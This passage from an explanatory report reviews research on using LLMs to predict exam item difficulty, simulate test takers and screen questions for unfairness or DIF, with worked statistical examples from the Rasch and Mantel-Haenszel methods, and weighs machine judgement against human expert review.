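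Xiong and colleagues therefore had LLMs judge the content. An LLM read two questions with their answers and said which one examinees would find harder. Each question met at least 40 others, and the LLM saw each pair twice, in both orders. If it changed its mind, each question got half a win. The researchers then gave each question a score, d, using the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_A − d_B))).

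This model has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second question in place of the person. Another statistical model, trained on 370 PANCE questions, predicted b (the Rasch difficulty) from the scores, simple features, and the LLMs' own answers to the questions.

On the other 158 PANCE questions, the best rank correlation was 0.49 and the smallest typical error was 1.01 logits. On the 201 USMLE questions, the best rank correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the 2024 winner. Simply asking Claude Opus 5, a commercial LLM, to rate each question gave almost the same rank correlations, 0.49 and 0.44. But an exam body can run the longer procedure on its own computers, without sending secret questions to another company. The USMLE questions had been public since 2024, so the LLMs may have been trained on them, but the PANCE difficulties had not been public.

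In a companion study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 hundreds of questions with their real difficulties and had it describe what the hard ones had in common. Length and the number of options hardly mattered. Questions were easy when every clue pointed to the same answer. In one easy question, about a drowsy man who snores, the text names sleep apnoea and candidates must pick the finding that would support it (obesity). Questions were harder when clues were misleading or several options seemed plausible. These descriptions could help item writers, but giving them to 12 LLMs did not consistently improve their rankings of questions by difficulty.

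Results for school questions vary widely. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Razavi and Powers on 5,170 mathematics and reading questions for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. An LLM rated each question on features that experts had chosen, and a model based on those ratings predicted difficulty with correlations as high as 0.87. Questions for such different ages probably vary more in difficulty than those in one licensing exam, which would make them easier to rank.

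Predicting difficulty was harder on ENEM, a high-stakes exam that millions of Brazilian students take each year. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) asked ten LLMs to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but they consistently underestimated difficulty and did worse on questions with pictures, which they received as written descriptions. The paper recommends using LLMs to screen questions, with a correction for such biases, but not as the final authority on difficulty.

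### Having LLMs sit the exam

In the other method, the developer has an LLM answer new questions in the role of many different test takers, marks the answers, and fits an IRT model to them as if they came from a real pretest.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, simulated a class of 300 pupils for each of 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from NAEP, the US government's national assessment of school pupils. Each class had 75 pupils at the lowest of NAEP's four levels, 105 at the second, 75 at the third and 45 at the top. The prompt described what a pupil at the given level can do. Giving the pupils varied first names improved the predictions of difficulty, but the researchers could not establish why.

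When they combined three of Google's Gemma models, the share of simulated pupils who answered a question correctly correlated with the share of real pupils who did, at 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth and 0.82 in twelfth. Asking LLMs directly what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero. On medical questions, however, Xiong and colleagues found that the best direct judgements predicted difficulty better than the best simulated answers, so neither method is better for every exam.

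The simulated pupils were poor at making realistic mistakes. The wrong answer they chose most often was also the real pupils' most common one on only 31 to 47 percent of questions, depending on the model. A distractor picked at random would match a quarter to a third of the time. A simulated pretest of this kind therefore provides little evidence of whether the distractors work.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 LLMs without role-play on 549 NAEP questions in reading, history and economics, and 504 Cambridge reading questions. They treated the probability an LLM gave each option as the share of test takers who would choose it. Large LLMs put nearly all the probability on one option, while real test takers' answers were more spread out. The researchers therefore flattened the probabilities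 by whatever amount best fitted the real answers, so the results are a best case for the LLMs.

Even so, the correlations with facility were modest. They were highest on a set of intermediate-level Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the LLMs. On some fourth-grade history questions, certain LLMs had higher confidence in the key when the question was harder for pupils. Hardly any LLM predicted the spread of answers better than a rule that treated all distractors as equally attractive. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that developers should not pilot exams on LLMs that have not been trained on human answers.

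### Why strong models play weak students badly

A strong LLM can usually answer the question correctly, and telling it to play a weak student does not remove that ability. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 LLMs on questions from the USMLE, a Cambridge reading test and the SAT, an American college admissions test. Role-play typically changed an LLM's accuracy by less than one percentage point. More than 90 percent of the LLMs correctly answered 70 percent of the USMLE questions in the third that medical students found hardest.

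If simulated students answer almost every question correctly, their answers provide very little information about difficulty. Suppose 80 percent of real students answer one question correctly and 40 percent answer another correctly, while simulated students have a 99 percent chance of answering the first correctly and a 98 percent chance on the second. Out of 300 simulated answers to each question, about three would be wrong on the first and six on the second. Chance alone could easily produce or reverse a difference that small.

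Even an LLM that makes mistakes may not make the same ones as students. A student may get the removal item wrong because they don't know the home-state exception. If an LLM imitated a weak student by making random errors, its score would fall, but the errors wouldn't show which questions are hard.

Weaker LLMs sometimes simulate pupils better for this reason. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, Gemma-2-9B answered only 72 percent of the questions correctly, but the results of the fourth-graders it simulated had a correlation of 0.69 with those of real fourth-graders. Llama-3.3-70B answered 92 percent correctly and simulated pupils poorly. But weaker models don't always simulate pupils well. A smaller Llama model answered 81 percent correctly, and its correlation for fourth grade was only 0.42.

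Developers can learn somewhat more about a question's difficulty from the probability a model gives to the correct answer than from whether its final answer is correct. On the PANCE questions, the absolute correlation with difficulty was 0.14 for whether Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly and 0.39 for the probability it gave to the correct answer.

Training on real students' work can also make the simulation more realistic. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *SMART* for questions with written answers, starting from real answers, their marks and an IRT model of those marks.

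1. They trained a small LLM to reproduce real students' answers, given the question and each student's ability.
2. They showed it pairs of real answers to the same question and trained it to prefer the one whose mark was more probable, under the IRT model, for a student of that ability.
3. The LLM wrote thousands of answers to new questions, across the range of abilities.
4. Another LLM, trained on human marking, scored them.
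5. An IRT model of these scores gave the predicted difficulties.

After training, the ability stated in the prompt had a correlation of 0.77 with the score of the simulated answer on sixth-grade reading questions, compared with 0.02 for the same LLM without training. Predicted difficulty had a correlation of 0.67 with real difficulty across 49 questions, with a typical error of 0.62. Copying the difficulty of the most similar known question did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.60 and a typical error of 0.68. On 50 programming questions, the correlation between the LLM-based predictions and real difficulty was only 0.39. The reading data came from about 63,000 pupils, so the method suits an established exam that needs new questions, not a new exam with no candidates yet.

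In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided training by telling the LLM what each pupil could and could not do. They used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that call on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A pupil either has or lacks each skill, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. The table compares the most improved of eight LLM set-ups, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on, with 536 real pupils.

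| What the prompt said about the pupil | Rank correlation | Typical error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| A skill profile, all 32 equally likely | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| A skill profile, in realistic proportions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This is the best evidence that simulated test takers can improve without training. However, the realistic proportions came from the real pupils' answers to the same problems, and a new test would have no such answers. Few exams divide so neatly into skills. With 20 skills instead of five, there would be more than a million profiles.

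### What a good correlation can hide

A correlation does not show whether predictions are all too low or too close together. If five questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the software predicts −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, the correlation is perfect but the typical error is 1.66 logits. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers to algebra questions had a correlation of 0.83 with the real difficulties but a typical error of 1.90. The real difficulties all lay between −2 and 2, so predicting zero for every question would probably have given a smaller error.

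If the predicted difficulties are all wrong by the same amount, the estimates of candidates' ability will be wrong by that amount too. For example, an exam might have 175 equally hard questions, each half a logit harder than predicted. A candidate whose ability matches the true difficulty will answer about 50 percent correctly, rather than the 62 percent expected from the predictions, a difference of about 21 questions. The exam would therefore underestimate the candidate's ability by half a logit.

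An exam body can correct a shared error with equators, the reused questions of known difficulty, but large errors on individual questions may remain. If difficulties have a standard deviation of SD and the predictions have a correlation of r with them, the best straight-line correction leaves a typical error of

SD × √(1 − r²).

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the error by only 13 percent compared with predicting the average every time. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40 percent, and one of 0.9 by 56 percent.

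High reliability can be misleading too. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 simulated ones who matched the population in age, sex, education and region. The 14 items asked people to rate how well they could do things such as send a file without help, from "not at all" to "very much", rather than to answer exam questions. Song and Hong fitted a Rasch model for rating scales to the real adults' answers and used it to measure both groups.

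The simulated answers were almost as internally consistent as the real ones, with reliabilities of about 0.94. But on the seven computer items, real people chose the lowest rating 21 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for simulated people. About 14 percent of real people gave the lowest rating to all seven, and no simulated person did. A developer relying on the simulation would have added only harder items, even though the real population also needed easier ones.

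More detailed descriptions helped only a little. When the prompt said that a person had not used the internet in the past month, the LLM gave the lowest rating on 17 percent of the computer items, while real people in that position did so on 78 percent. These figures don't apply directly to exam questions, but the LLM had the same trouble representing people with little skill.

### What a prediction is worth

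An exam body can compare a prediction with the real answers it might replace. Under the Rasch model, each answer gives P(1 − P) of information about difficulty. If the test takers' abilities are known and well matched to the question, P is about one half and each answer gives 0.25. The standard error from n answers is then

1 / √(0.25n) = 2 / √n.

Setting this equal to a prediction's typical error, e, gives n = 4/e².

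| Prediction | Typical error (logits) | Equivalent real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, GPT-3.5's answers | 1.90 | 1 |
| PANCE, simple features only | 1.16 | 3 |
| PANCE, best combination with LLMs | 1.01 | 4 |
| Fractions, best skill profiles | 0.90 | 5 |
| Hypothetical | 0.70 | 8 |
| Hypothetical | 0.30 | 44 |

Simple features, such as question length, were nearly useless on the PANCE, so the second row is close to what an exam body would get by predicting the average for every question. Using LLMs therefore added about as much information as one more real answer per question. Predictions are equivalent to more answers when questions suit the test takers less well. With a facility of 0.9, for example, the best PANCE prediction would be worth about 11 answers, but exam bodies usually collect hundreds.

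A prediction can still be combined with real answers. If its errors are independent of theirs, the information adds up:

1 / SE² = 1 / e² + n / 4.

| Real answers | Standard error without a prediction | With a prediction, error 0.7 | With a prediction, error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |

Suppose 100 answers to the removal item suggest a difficulty of −0.5, but the software predicted 0.5. The combined estimate is an average of the two, weighted by the information in each. If the prediction has an error of 0.7, its weight is 1/0.49 ≈ 2, the answers' weight is 100/4 = 25, and the combined estimate is −0.42. If the error is 0.3, the prediction's weight is about 11 and the combined estimate is −0.19.

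An exam body therefore needs to know how accurate its predictions are. If it assumes an error of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.7, estimates that combine the predictions with 100 answers will have a typical error of about 0.26. It would do better to use the answers alone, which give a typical error of 0.20.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Rough predictions are good enough for choosing which drafts to pretest, since the exam body will still check those drafts on real candidates. The best LLM judge in Xiong and colleagues' study picked the harder of two questions only about 64 percent of the time, but more than 80 percent when the two differed most in difficulty. Such a judge could therefore help find drafts that are far too easy or too hard, which were common among GPT-4o's questions in the Polish trial.

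Such a screen would still make many mistakes. If predicted and real difficulties follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, about a third of the questions predicted to be in the hardest tenth are actually in it, and about a sixth are easier than average. As with other automatic checks, these mistakes matter less when drafts are easy to replace.

An exam body could also use predictions as starting values, spreading hard questions evenly across pretest booklets and then updating each estimate as answers arrive. Starting from a prediction helps most when few candidates will see each question. Reaching a standard error of 0.20 takes 100 answers without a prediction, 92 with a prediction whose error is 0.7, and 56 with one whose error is 0.3. Only the last would be a large saving, and none of the licensing exam results comes near an error of 0.3.

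### Scoring questions that nobody has tried

The strongest argument for skipping pretesting is that errors can cancel out over a long exam. If 175 predictions have independent errors of about 1 logit that average zero, their average will be off by about 1/√175 = 0.08 logits. Estimating a candidate's ability from 175 answers leaves an uncertainty of at least 2/√175 = 0.15 logits. Predictions that are poor for single questions could therefore be adequate for a whole exam. One precedent is a 1993 paper by Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky, cited by Xiong and colleagues, on using information about questions to supplement or replace candidates' answers when linking a new exam to an established scale.

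Proponents can add that some exams are not pretested, so a prediction just has to be more accurate than experts' estimates, which Zhou and colleagues say agree only moderately with real difficulty. It is fair to judge proposals such as South Korea's plan to predict difficulty with AI by this standard.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. SMART overestimated the difficulty of questions about a passage's main idea, because even its most able simulated pupils tended to list facts instead of summarising. An exam with many such questions would have many errors in the same direction. Averaging several LLMs may not help, because Li and colleagues found that LLMs agreed with one another more than with real students. Errors also matter more in adaptive tests, which are shorter and give candidates different questions. Over 30 questions, even independent errors of 1 logit would shift a score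 by about 0.18 logits, and the shift would vary between candidates.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that their correlations are too low to justify replacing pretesting. Even an accurate prediction of difficulty would replace only part of pretesting, since pretests also measure discrimination and help reveal errors in the answer key.

An exam body that skips pretesting, as California did for 165 bar exam questions in February 2025, can still estimate difficulty from candidates' answers before it releases scores, provided the exam also includes equators (questions whose difficulty is already known). But it will find any faulty questions only after candidates have spent time on them.

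## Finding questions that are unfair to some groups

A question can have a correct key and a suitable difficulty but still disadvantage some candidates for reasons unrelated to what the exam measures. Before the exam, exam bodies have reviewers read each question for content that might upset candidates or require outside knowledge. After candidates have answered it, statisticians check for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in results between equally able people from different groups. Software can help reviewers, and some researchers are trying to predict DIF from a question's wording.

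### Upsetting content, outside knowledge and DIF

*Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024) uses two short exchanges from an English test to illustrate the problems that reviewers look for. In one, a speaker asks whether the other has heard that Luis is in hospital, and the reply mentions a bad case of Covid-19. A candidate who has lost a relative to the disease may find it hard to concentrate, so their answer may depend on their composure as well as their English.

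In the other question, someone asks whether you went to one of The Eras Tour shows, and the correct reply is that you love Taylor Swift. A fluent speaker who has never heard of the tour could get this wrong. In the researchers' revision, the person asks about "the music concert" instead, and the correct reply is praise for the performance.

DIF is a pattern in candidates' answers, so nobody can see it by reading the question. An insulting question may show no DIF if the people it insults still answer correctly. A question may also show DIF and still be fair. In the Polish trial of GPT-4o's questions, Muszyński and colleagues found moderate DIF in four science questions. Three, all about electrical conductivity, favoured boys, and one about staying healthy favoured girls. If girls had learned less than boys about electricity, the conductivity questions measured a real difference in knowledge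 of a topic that belongs in the test. Reviewers have to decide whether the topic or something irrelevant in the wording caused the gap.

### How machine drafting can make questions less fair

LLMs learn from existing text, including its stereotypes. In a batch of 200 law questions, a model might make nearly every judge a man and give most of the accused names that are common in one ethnic minority. Each question could pass review by itself, but a candidate who met several of them might notice the pattern. Software can find such patterns by counting names, jobs and roles across the batch.

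Settings can be just as narrow. A model that draws mainly on American text may write about Fahrenheit temperatures or the Fourth of July without being asked to. Duolingo gives the example of cricket. Indian test takers know the sport better, on average, than people from many European countries, so they may have more to say about a picture of a match even if their English is no better. A developer can ask for varied settings but still has to check the results, as Duolingo found when 25 academic subjects dominated its listening scenarios.

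Unnecessary language is another risk, because an LLM can easily add a long story to a simple calculation. "A garden is 8 m long and 5 m wide. What is its area?" tests multiplication. If the model adds a retired botanist who is "contemplating the acquisition of the garden", the question also tests vocabulary. In an English test, difficult vocabulary may be part of what the test is meant to measure, so the prompt needs to specify which difficulties are intended.

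Using pictures instead of words helps some candidates but creates barriers for others. A blind candidate needs a description that a screen reader can read aloud. The Polish team prompted GPT-4o to describe any picture or table in detail, and an exam body could adapt such descriptions for screen readers. But if a question asks which triangle is equilateral, a description that mentions "three equal sides" gives away the answer. A graph whose lines differ only in colour may be unreadable for a colour-blind candidate, and a complicated table may make no sense when a screen reader reads it cell by cell. Software can find missing descriptions and poor contrast, but the exam body needs screen-reader users to try the adapted question to learn whether it is as hard as the original.

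Duolingo (2025) reports that extra time did not always improve performance, especially when several demanding tasks came in quick succession, and that its effects for autistic test takers were mixed. People from countries with limited disability support were also less likely to request accommodations, even when they might have benefited. An exam body that identifies disabled candidates by their accommodation requests will therefore miss some of them when it checks for DIF.

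### How the Mantel-Haenszel test finds DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a common way to measure DIF. Statisticians sort candidates into levels of ability, usually by their scores on the whole exam, and compare two groups within each level. The group that might have an advantage is called the reference group, and the other is the focal group. At level k, R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference-group candidates who answered correctly and incorrectly, F₁ and F₀ are the same numbers for the focal group, and n is the total. The test then combines the levels into one odds ratio:

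α = Σ(R₁F₀ / n) / Σ(F₁R₀ / n).

If α is 2, the reference group's odds of answering correctly are twice those of focal-group candidates with the same ability. Statisticians usually convert α to another scale:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α).

A negative Δ means that the question favours the reference group, and zero means that it favours neither.

The following invented figures show why matching by ability matters.

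| Score on the whole exam | Reference group, correct | Focal group, correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Low | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| **All** | **68 of 100** | **52 of 100** |

The groups differ by 16 percentage points overall, but in both groups 80 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers answer correctly. Here α = (3.36 + 5.04) / (3.36 + 5.04) = 1, so Δ is zero and there is no DIF.

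Now consider the bar exam question about a poisoned "hoagie". Suppose that, among candidates of equal ability, 60 of 100 from places where people use the word answer correctly, compared with 43 of 100 from elsewhere. With only one level of ability, n cancels out:

α = (60 × 57) / (43 × 40) ≈ 1.99

Δ = −2.35 × ln(1.99) ≈ −1.6.

In Rasch terms, the question is ln(1.99), or about 0.69 logits, harder for people who don't use the word.

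Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the usual classification. DIF is negligible if Δ is between −1 and 1 or is not significantly different from zero. It is large if Δ is at least 1.5 in either direction and also significantly beyond 1. Anything between these is intermediate. The hoagie question's Δ is in the large range, but its standard error is

2.35 × √(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/43 + 1/57) ≈ 0.67,

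so the result is significantly different from zero but not significantly beyond −1. Under the full rule, the DIF is only intermediate. If the percentages stayed the same, the exam body would need about 330 people in each group to classify it as large.

One such question lowers the disadvantaged group's average score by 0.17 marks. Twenty that all favour the same group would lower it by 3.4 marks, enough to make some people near the pass mark fail.

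Checks for unfair questions need large groups, which leaves many candidates unprotected. If a group makes up 2 percent of candidates, about 16,500 people must answer a question before an exam body has 330 answers from that group. Machine drafting can make this harder by spreading the same number of candidates over more questions. According to Naismith and colleagues, Duolingo's question pool is so large that two test sessions are unlikely to share even one question. This protects well against leaks, but answers to each question accumulate slowly.

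The test also misses a bias that affects every question equally. If all the questions on an exam were 0.69 logits harder for one group, that group's estimated abilities would fall by 0.69 logits. Statisticians would then match its members with weaker people from the other group, and every Δ would be about zero. This could happen if one LLM wrote the whole exam and gave every question the same cultural slant. The exam body would need a separate measure of ability without the same slant to detect this bias.

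### Whether machine-drafted questions have more DIF

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare DIF in machine-drafted and human-written questions. The Polish trial is the clearest example. Four of its questions showed DIF, two from GPT-4o and two from TIMSS, and Muszyński and colleagues conclude that the two sets did not differ in DIF.

That is weak evidence that the questions were equally fair. Only about 150 boys and 150 girls answered each one, and the researchers required stronger evidence than usual to flag a question because they were testing so many at once. By a rough calculation, a question of medium difficulty needed a Δ of about 2 to have even a 50 percent chance of being flagged. The trial could have missed many questions with DIF that exam bodies would call large. It also compared only boys and girls, so it provides no evidence about pupils from poorer families or those still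 learning Polish.

GPT-4o tended to repeat itself, and electrical conductivity was one of the topics it used most often. A test with too many questions on this topic could favour boys overall, even if each question was reasonable to ask.

After people had reviewed both kinds for fairness, machine-drafted and human-written questions on the Duolingo English Test showed similar amounts of differential item functioning (DIF) overall, but the amounts differed for some groups. An overall comparison can therefore hide that switching from human to machine drafting helps one group and harms another.

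*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of a course exam written with GPT-4o-mini, but it compares students of above-average and below-average ability, not men and women or people from different backgrounds. For one question, the estimated gap between the two groups was 76.61 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of about 10³³. No real question could have such a large gap, so the statistical model probably failed to produce a valid estimate, as can happen when there are few students or nearly everyone in one group gives the same answer. G-TELP, an English test provider, is comparing AI-written and human-written listening questions for cultural, linguistic, gender and socio-economic bias, but its study measures the bias that people perceive.

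Template-based questions allow a more powerful check, because an exam body can combine the answers to all the questions from one template. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* used 48 templates to produce 612 picture-based mathematics questions, with little text, for pupils in Luxembourg. The researchers used data from 35,058 pupils to test whether each "radical", a feature meant to change the difficulty, had the same effect in different groups, and they found meaningful differences. If a feature such as larger numbers makes questions much harder for one group only, the developer can correct the template instead of finding the affected questions one by one. The study didn't compare these questions with human-written ones, so it can't show whether template-based questions are fairer.

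### Software that flags unfair drafts

Stowe and colleagues, most of whom worked at ETS, tested whether software could find fairness problems before human reviewers read the drafts. They used 601 texts that GPT-4 had written for an English test. ETS's reviewers had already rejected all of them for various reasons, so the researchers could publish them. Content experts found fairness problems in 118 of the texts. Of these, 57 required outside knowledge, skills or abilities, and 74 had content likely to cause strong emotions, so 13 had both problems.

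The researchers then gave GPT-4 different instructions for finding these problems. One was a short, general request to avoid bias, toxic content and negative emotion. Another summarised ETS's fairness guidelines. A third listed specific problems that reviewers had found in this kind of text, such as golf, car accidents and Fahrenheit units. They also tried adding three examples of problem texts and three of acceptable ones, with explanations. The rates they report correspond to the counts below.

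| Instructions to GPT-4 | Problem texts caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 24) | Problem texts caught, unfamiliar tasks (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of guidelines | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| List of known problems | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| List and examples | 16 | 4 | 5 |

The best method also had GPT-4 rewrite its instructions whenever it made a mistake. This raised F1, which combines sensitivity and precision, to 0.79. No method scored above about 0.5 on two types of task that the researchers had kept out of development. Rewriting the instructions too many times made them contradictory, so the researchers recommend using only 6 to 20 texts for this step.

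GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably do better, but some difficulties would remain. Half of the texts in the main test had fairness problems, compared with about a fifth of the full collection. In 1,000 texts with that lower rate, the method in the last row of the table would correctly flag about 133 of the 200 problem texts and wrongly flag about 133 of the other 800, so about half its flags would be false alarms.

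Outside knowledge was much harder to detect than upsetting content. A small language model, DeBERTa, caught 75 percent of the texts with emotional problems but only 8 percent of those that required outside knowledge. The best result for outside knowledge was 47 percent, achieved using the list of known problems. A serious illness is upsetting in almost any context, but a reference to Taylor Swift is a problem only if candidates need to understand it to pass an English test. Detecting such references requires information about what the test is meant to measure and what its candidates are likely to know.

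The same list would therefore work badly in another exam. It bans disease, accidents and any specialist knowledge of law or medicine, which would rule out most of a medical exam. A question about liability for a harmful product needs somebody to suffer harm, such as food poisoning. Banning every unfamiliar subject could also leave only settings that the majority recognises, and Stowe and colleagues warn that too many flags could reduce the content's diversity.

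Maeda and Lu's 2026 model for predicting rejections had similar trouble, catching only 27 percent of the questions the testing programme had rejected for reasons such as bias. Maeda and Lu suggest that such judgements may require cultural knowledge that is hard to learn from a question's text, and they call human review essential for finding these problems.

### Predicting DIF from the wording

In a 2025 study, Maeda and Lu trained DeBERTa to predict DIF from the text of English and mathematics questions in American state tests. The data comparing boys and girls covered 42,176 questions, each answered by an average of about 1,300 pupils of each sex. Only 6 percent of the questions had a Δ of at least 1 in either direction, and just over 1 percent reached 1.5.

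They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the words in the question. Suppose the model predicts a Δ of −0.8 for the poisoning question and SHAP attributes −0.5 of that to "hoagie". The writer could replace the word with "sandwich" and run the model again before any candidate sees the question.

The predictions were too weak to replace real DIF tests. Across eight pairs of groups, they explained between 4 and 32 percent of the variation in DIF. The values of Δ comparing boys with girls had a standard deviation of 0.52. Even if the model explained 32 percent of that variation, its predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.52 × √0.32 = 0.29, so they would almost never reach 1. An exam body would have to send reviewers the questions with the most extreme predictions, and many of those questions would have little or no DIF.

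Many of the words the model linked to DIF reflected small topics that the blueprint deliberately includes. Removing "conductivity" from a science test might reduce the gap between boys and girls, but only by leaving out something the test is meant to measure. Maeda and Lu suggest this may explain why experts who review questions with DIF often can't agree on a cause.

They hope their approach will help groups too small for ordinary DIF analysis. But a model can learn only from the groups in its data. If an exam body has never compared deaf and hearing candidates, the model will flag a phrase that is a barrier for deaf people only if the phrase also affects a group in the data. The training questions had already been through a process designed to remove bias, so they contained few of the cruder faults that an unedited LLM draft might have. The model lacked the accompanying passage for more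 than a third of the questions, and the passage itself could be the source of the DIF.

### How Duolingo combines reviewers and statistics

Duolingo uses both human reviewers and statistics to catch problems that either might miss alone. Naismith and colleagues say that each item has two or three fairness reviewers, chosen to represent different identities, locations, jobs and language backgrounds, and that Duolingo uses their ratings to improve its automatic filters. Duolingo then regularly checks the answers of real test takers for DIF. When it finds DIF in an item, it retires the item and has a panel of experts examine it.

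Its statisticians also look at combinations of characteristics. A question might favour young women and disadvantage older women by the same amount, so comparing all women with all men would show nothing. They also check whether screen size affects picture questions, since the test should not measure how well someone can see a small screen. Each further division makes the groups smaller, so these checks need even more answers. According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024), Duolingo produces weekly reports that track changes in who takes the test, because a new population can introduce DIF.

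Duolingo's researchers have also tested whether trained reviewers can predict which items will show DIF. The reviewers were better at spotting DIF between men and women than between nationalities, and did slightly better on items with pictures. One writing prompt about academic preferences favoured Chinese test takers. Jacqueline Church, one of the researchers, said it "wasn't something we would have flagged as problematic".

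This is a strong reason to keep the statistical check even when the reviewers are diverse and well trained. But the check happens after the test, so some people will already have received scores that depended on the faulty item. For groups too small to analyse, human review may be the only protection. Duolingo's own staff wrote the published accounts and didn't report how many items either check removes, so outsiders can't tell how well the two checks work together.

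### Who decides what is unfair

If an exam body replaced its fairness reviewers with software, affected communities would lose one of their few opportunities to influence the exam. Reviewers predict things like whether candidates will know a word or find a story distressing, and a good enough model might do that as well as a person. But reviewers also help decide how an exam may portray people. A disabled reviewer can object to a question that treats disability as a tragedy, even if it would not change anyone's score. An LLM might flag the question for the same reason, but no disabled person would have had a say in the decision.

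Ideas about fairness also change. ETS says fairness has traditionally meant treating people equally, partly by keeping harmful content out of tests. It calls its own guidelines transitional because newer definitions are emerging. It also wants its reviewers to be as diverse as possible. Software trained on past reviewers' decisions would keep applying those reviewers' standards.

Supporters of automated screening can reply that small panels don't represent everyone either. Two or three reviewers can't speak for all the people in more than 200 countries and territories who take Duolingo's test. Software can check every draft against the same list of concerns, including those of communities with nobody on the panel.

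This is a good argument for adding software to the panel, but a weaker one for replacing the panel, since people still have to decide what goes on the list. If the list leaves out a group's concerns, the software will miss them in every question it checks. An exam body could ask affected communities to write and update the list, and pay some of their members to read a sample of the draft questions that the software passes. Duolingo surveys test takers about what they would like to read in the test, although Burstein and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the design process fully democratic.

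## What human review adds, and what is lost without it

Exam bodies have traditionally relied on people to judge whether an item is fair, whether it is correct, and whether it belongs in the exam. An exam body that hands those decisions to software needs other evidence that its scores mean what it says they mean.

### What an expert's approval is evidence of

Researchers usually distinguish five kinds of validity evidence. Content evidence shows that the questions match what the exam is meant to measure, and response-process evidence shows that candidates answer them using the intended knowledge or reasoning. The other three concern how answers to different questions relate to each other (internal structure), how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of the test.

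AI MedEd Observatory's *What Can AI Do in Medical Education?* summarises a 2026 review by Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli of 71 studies of AI-written medical questions. All 71 reported content evidence, and most relied on expert review instead of testing learners. Only 31 reported on internal structure and 25 on consequences.

Pretest statistics can't replace content evidence, because a question based on an overturned rule may still separate strong candidates from weak ones. For the question about removal (moving a lawsuit to federal court), that evidence is the drafter's citation, the outside reviewers' agreement on the correct answer, and the committee's judgement that a new lawyer should know the home-state exception.

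The exam body also knows who made these judgements. Under the 2014 *Standards*, it should document its expert reviewers' qualifications, experience and training. If a candidate fails and challenges the item, the exam body can ask the reviewers why they approved it, look for conflicts of interest, and have other experts examine their reasons. An LLM can also explain its verdict, but it may explain it differently the next time, and it has no professional standing to lose.

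Having a person in the process does not guarantee these benefits. Lorié and Dadey argue that the threat to validity grows as people depend more on an AI system. Dependence is low when experts know enough to reject bad drafts and can write the question themselves if necessary, and high when people rely on output they can't evaluate. Approval from a reviewer who doesn't know the subject adds very little evidence that an LLM's draft is valid.

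### The case for machine judgement

Human approval is also weaker evidence of a question's quality than it may seem. Reviewers get tired, disagree, predict difficulty poorly and approve faulty questions. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) studied a Swiss national exam for doctors specialising in gynaecology and obstetrics. The exam reused 94 questions that a review board had approved and that had been analysed statistically after earlier exams. The exam body still had to drop five of them after the exam for factual or formal reasons.

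Human writers make many of the same mistakes as LLMs. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts reviewed questions for a high-stakes emergency medicine exam. They judged 4 percent of the human-written questions and 6 percent of the AI-written ones factually incorrect, and found writing faults in 35 percent and 37 percent, respectively.

The best argument for machine judgement is that developers can measure its accuracy. They can run a program on thousands of questions with known faults, which no committee would have time to read. People trust a laboratory instrument because somebody has tested it, even though it gives no reasons for its readings. If a program caught more wrong answer keys than expert panels did, its approval would be better evidence of correctness than theirs. A current LLM may also be able to draw on more case law than any single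 reviewer.

Suárez-Álvarez and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as one more rater and calculating how well it agrees with the others. They cite research in which LLMs predicted the correlations between personality questions more accurately than human experts did.

Machine evidence is already good for some judgements. Aydin and colleagues found that two LLMs agreed almost perfectly with experts on which questions had negative wording, but only weakly on whether a question tested its intended learning outcome. Lorié and Dadey cite one study in which an LLM passed 18 percent of bad reading questions, and another in which a group of LLMs passed 17 percent of the medical licensing questions that clinicians had judged flawed.

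Newer models may well do better, but developers would still be able to measure their accuracy only on questions whose faults are known. Those faults are identified by experts, or through complaints and statistics after an exam. When the law changes, developers need new examples. An exam body that stopped using expert reviewers would gradually lose its means of testing the software that replaced them.

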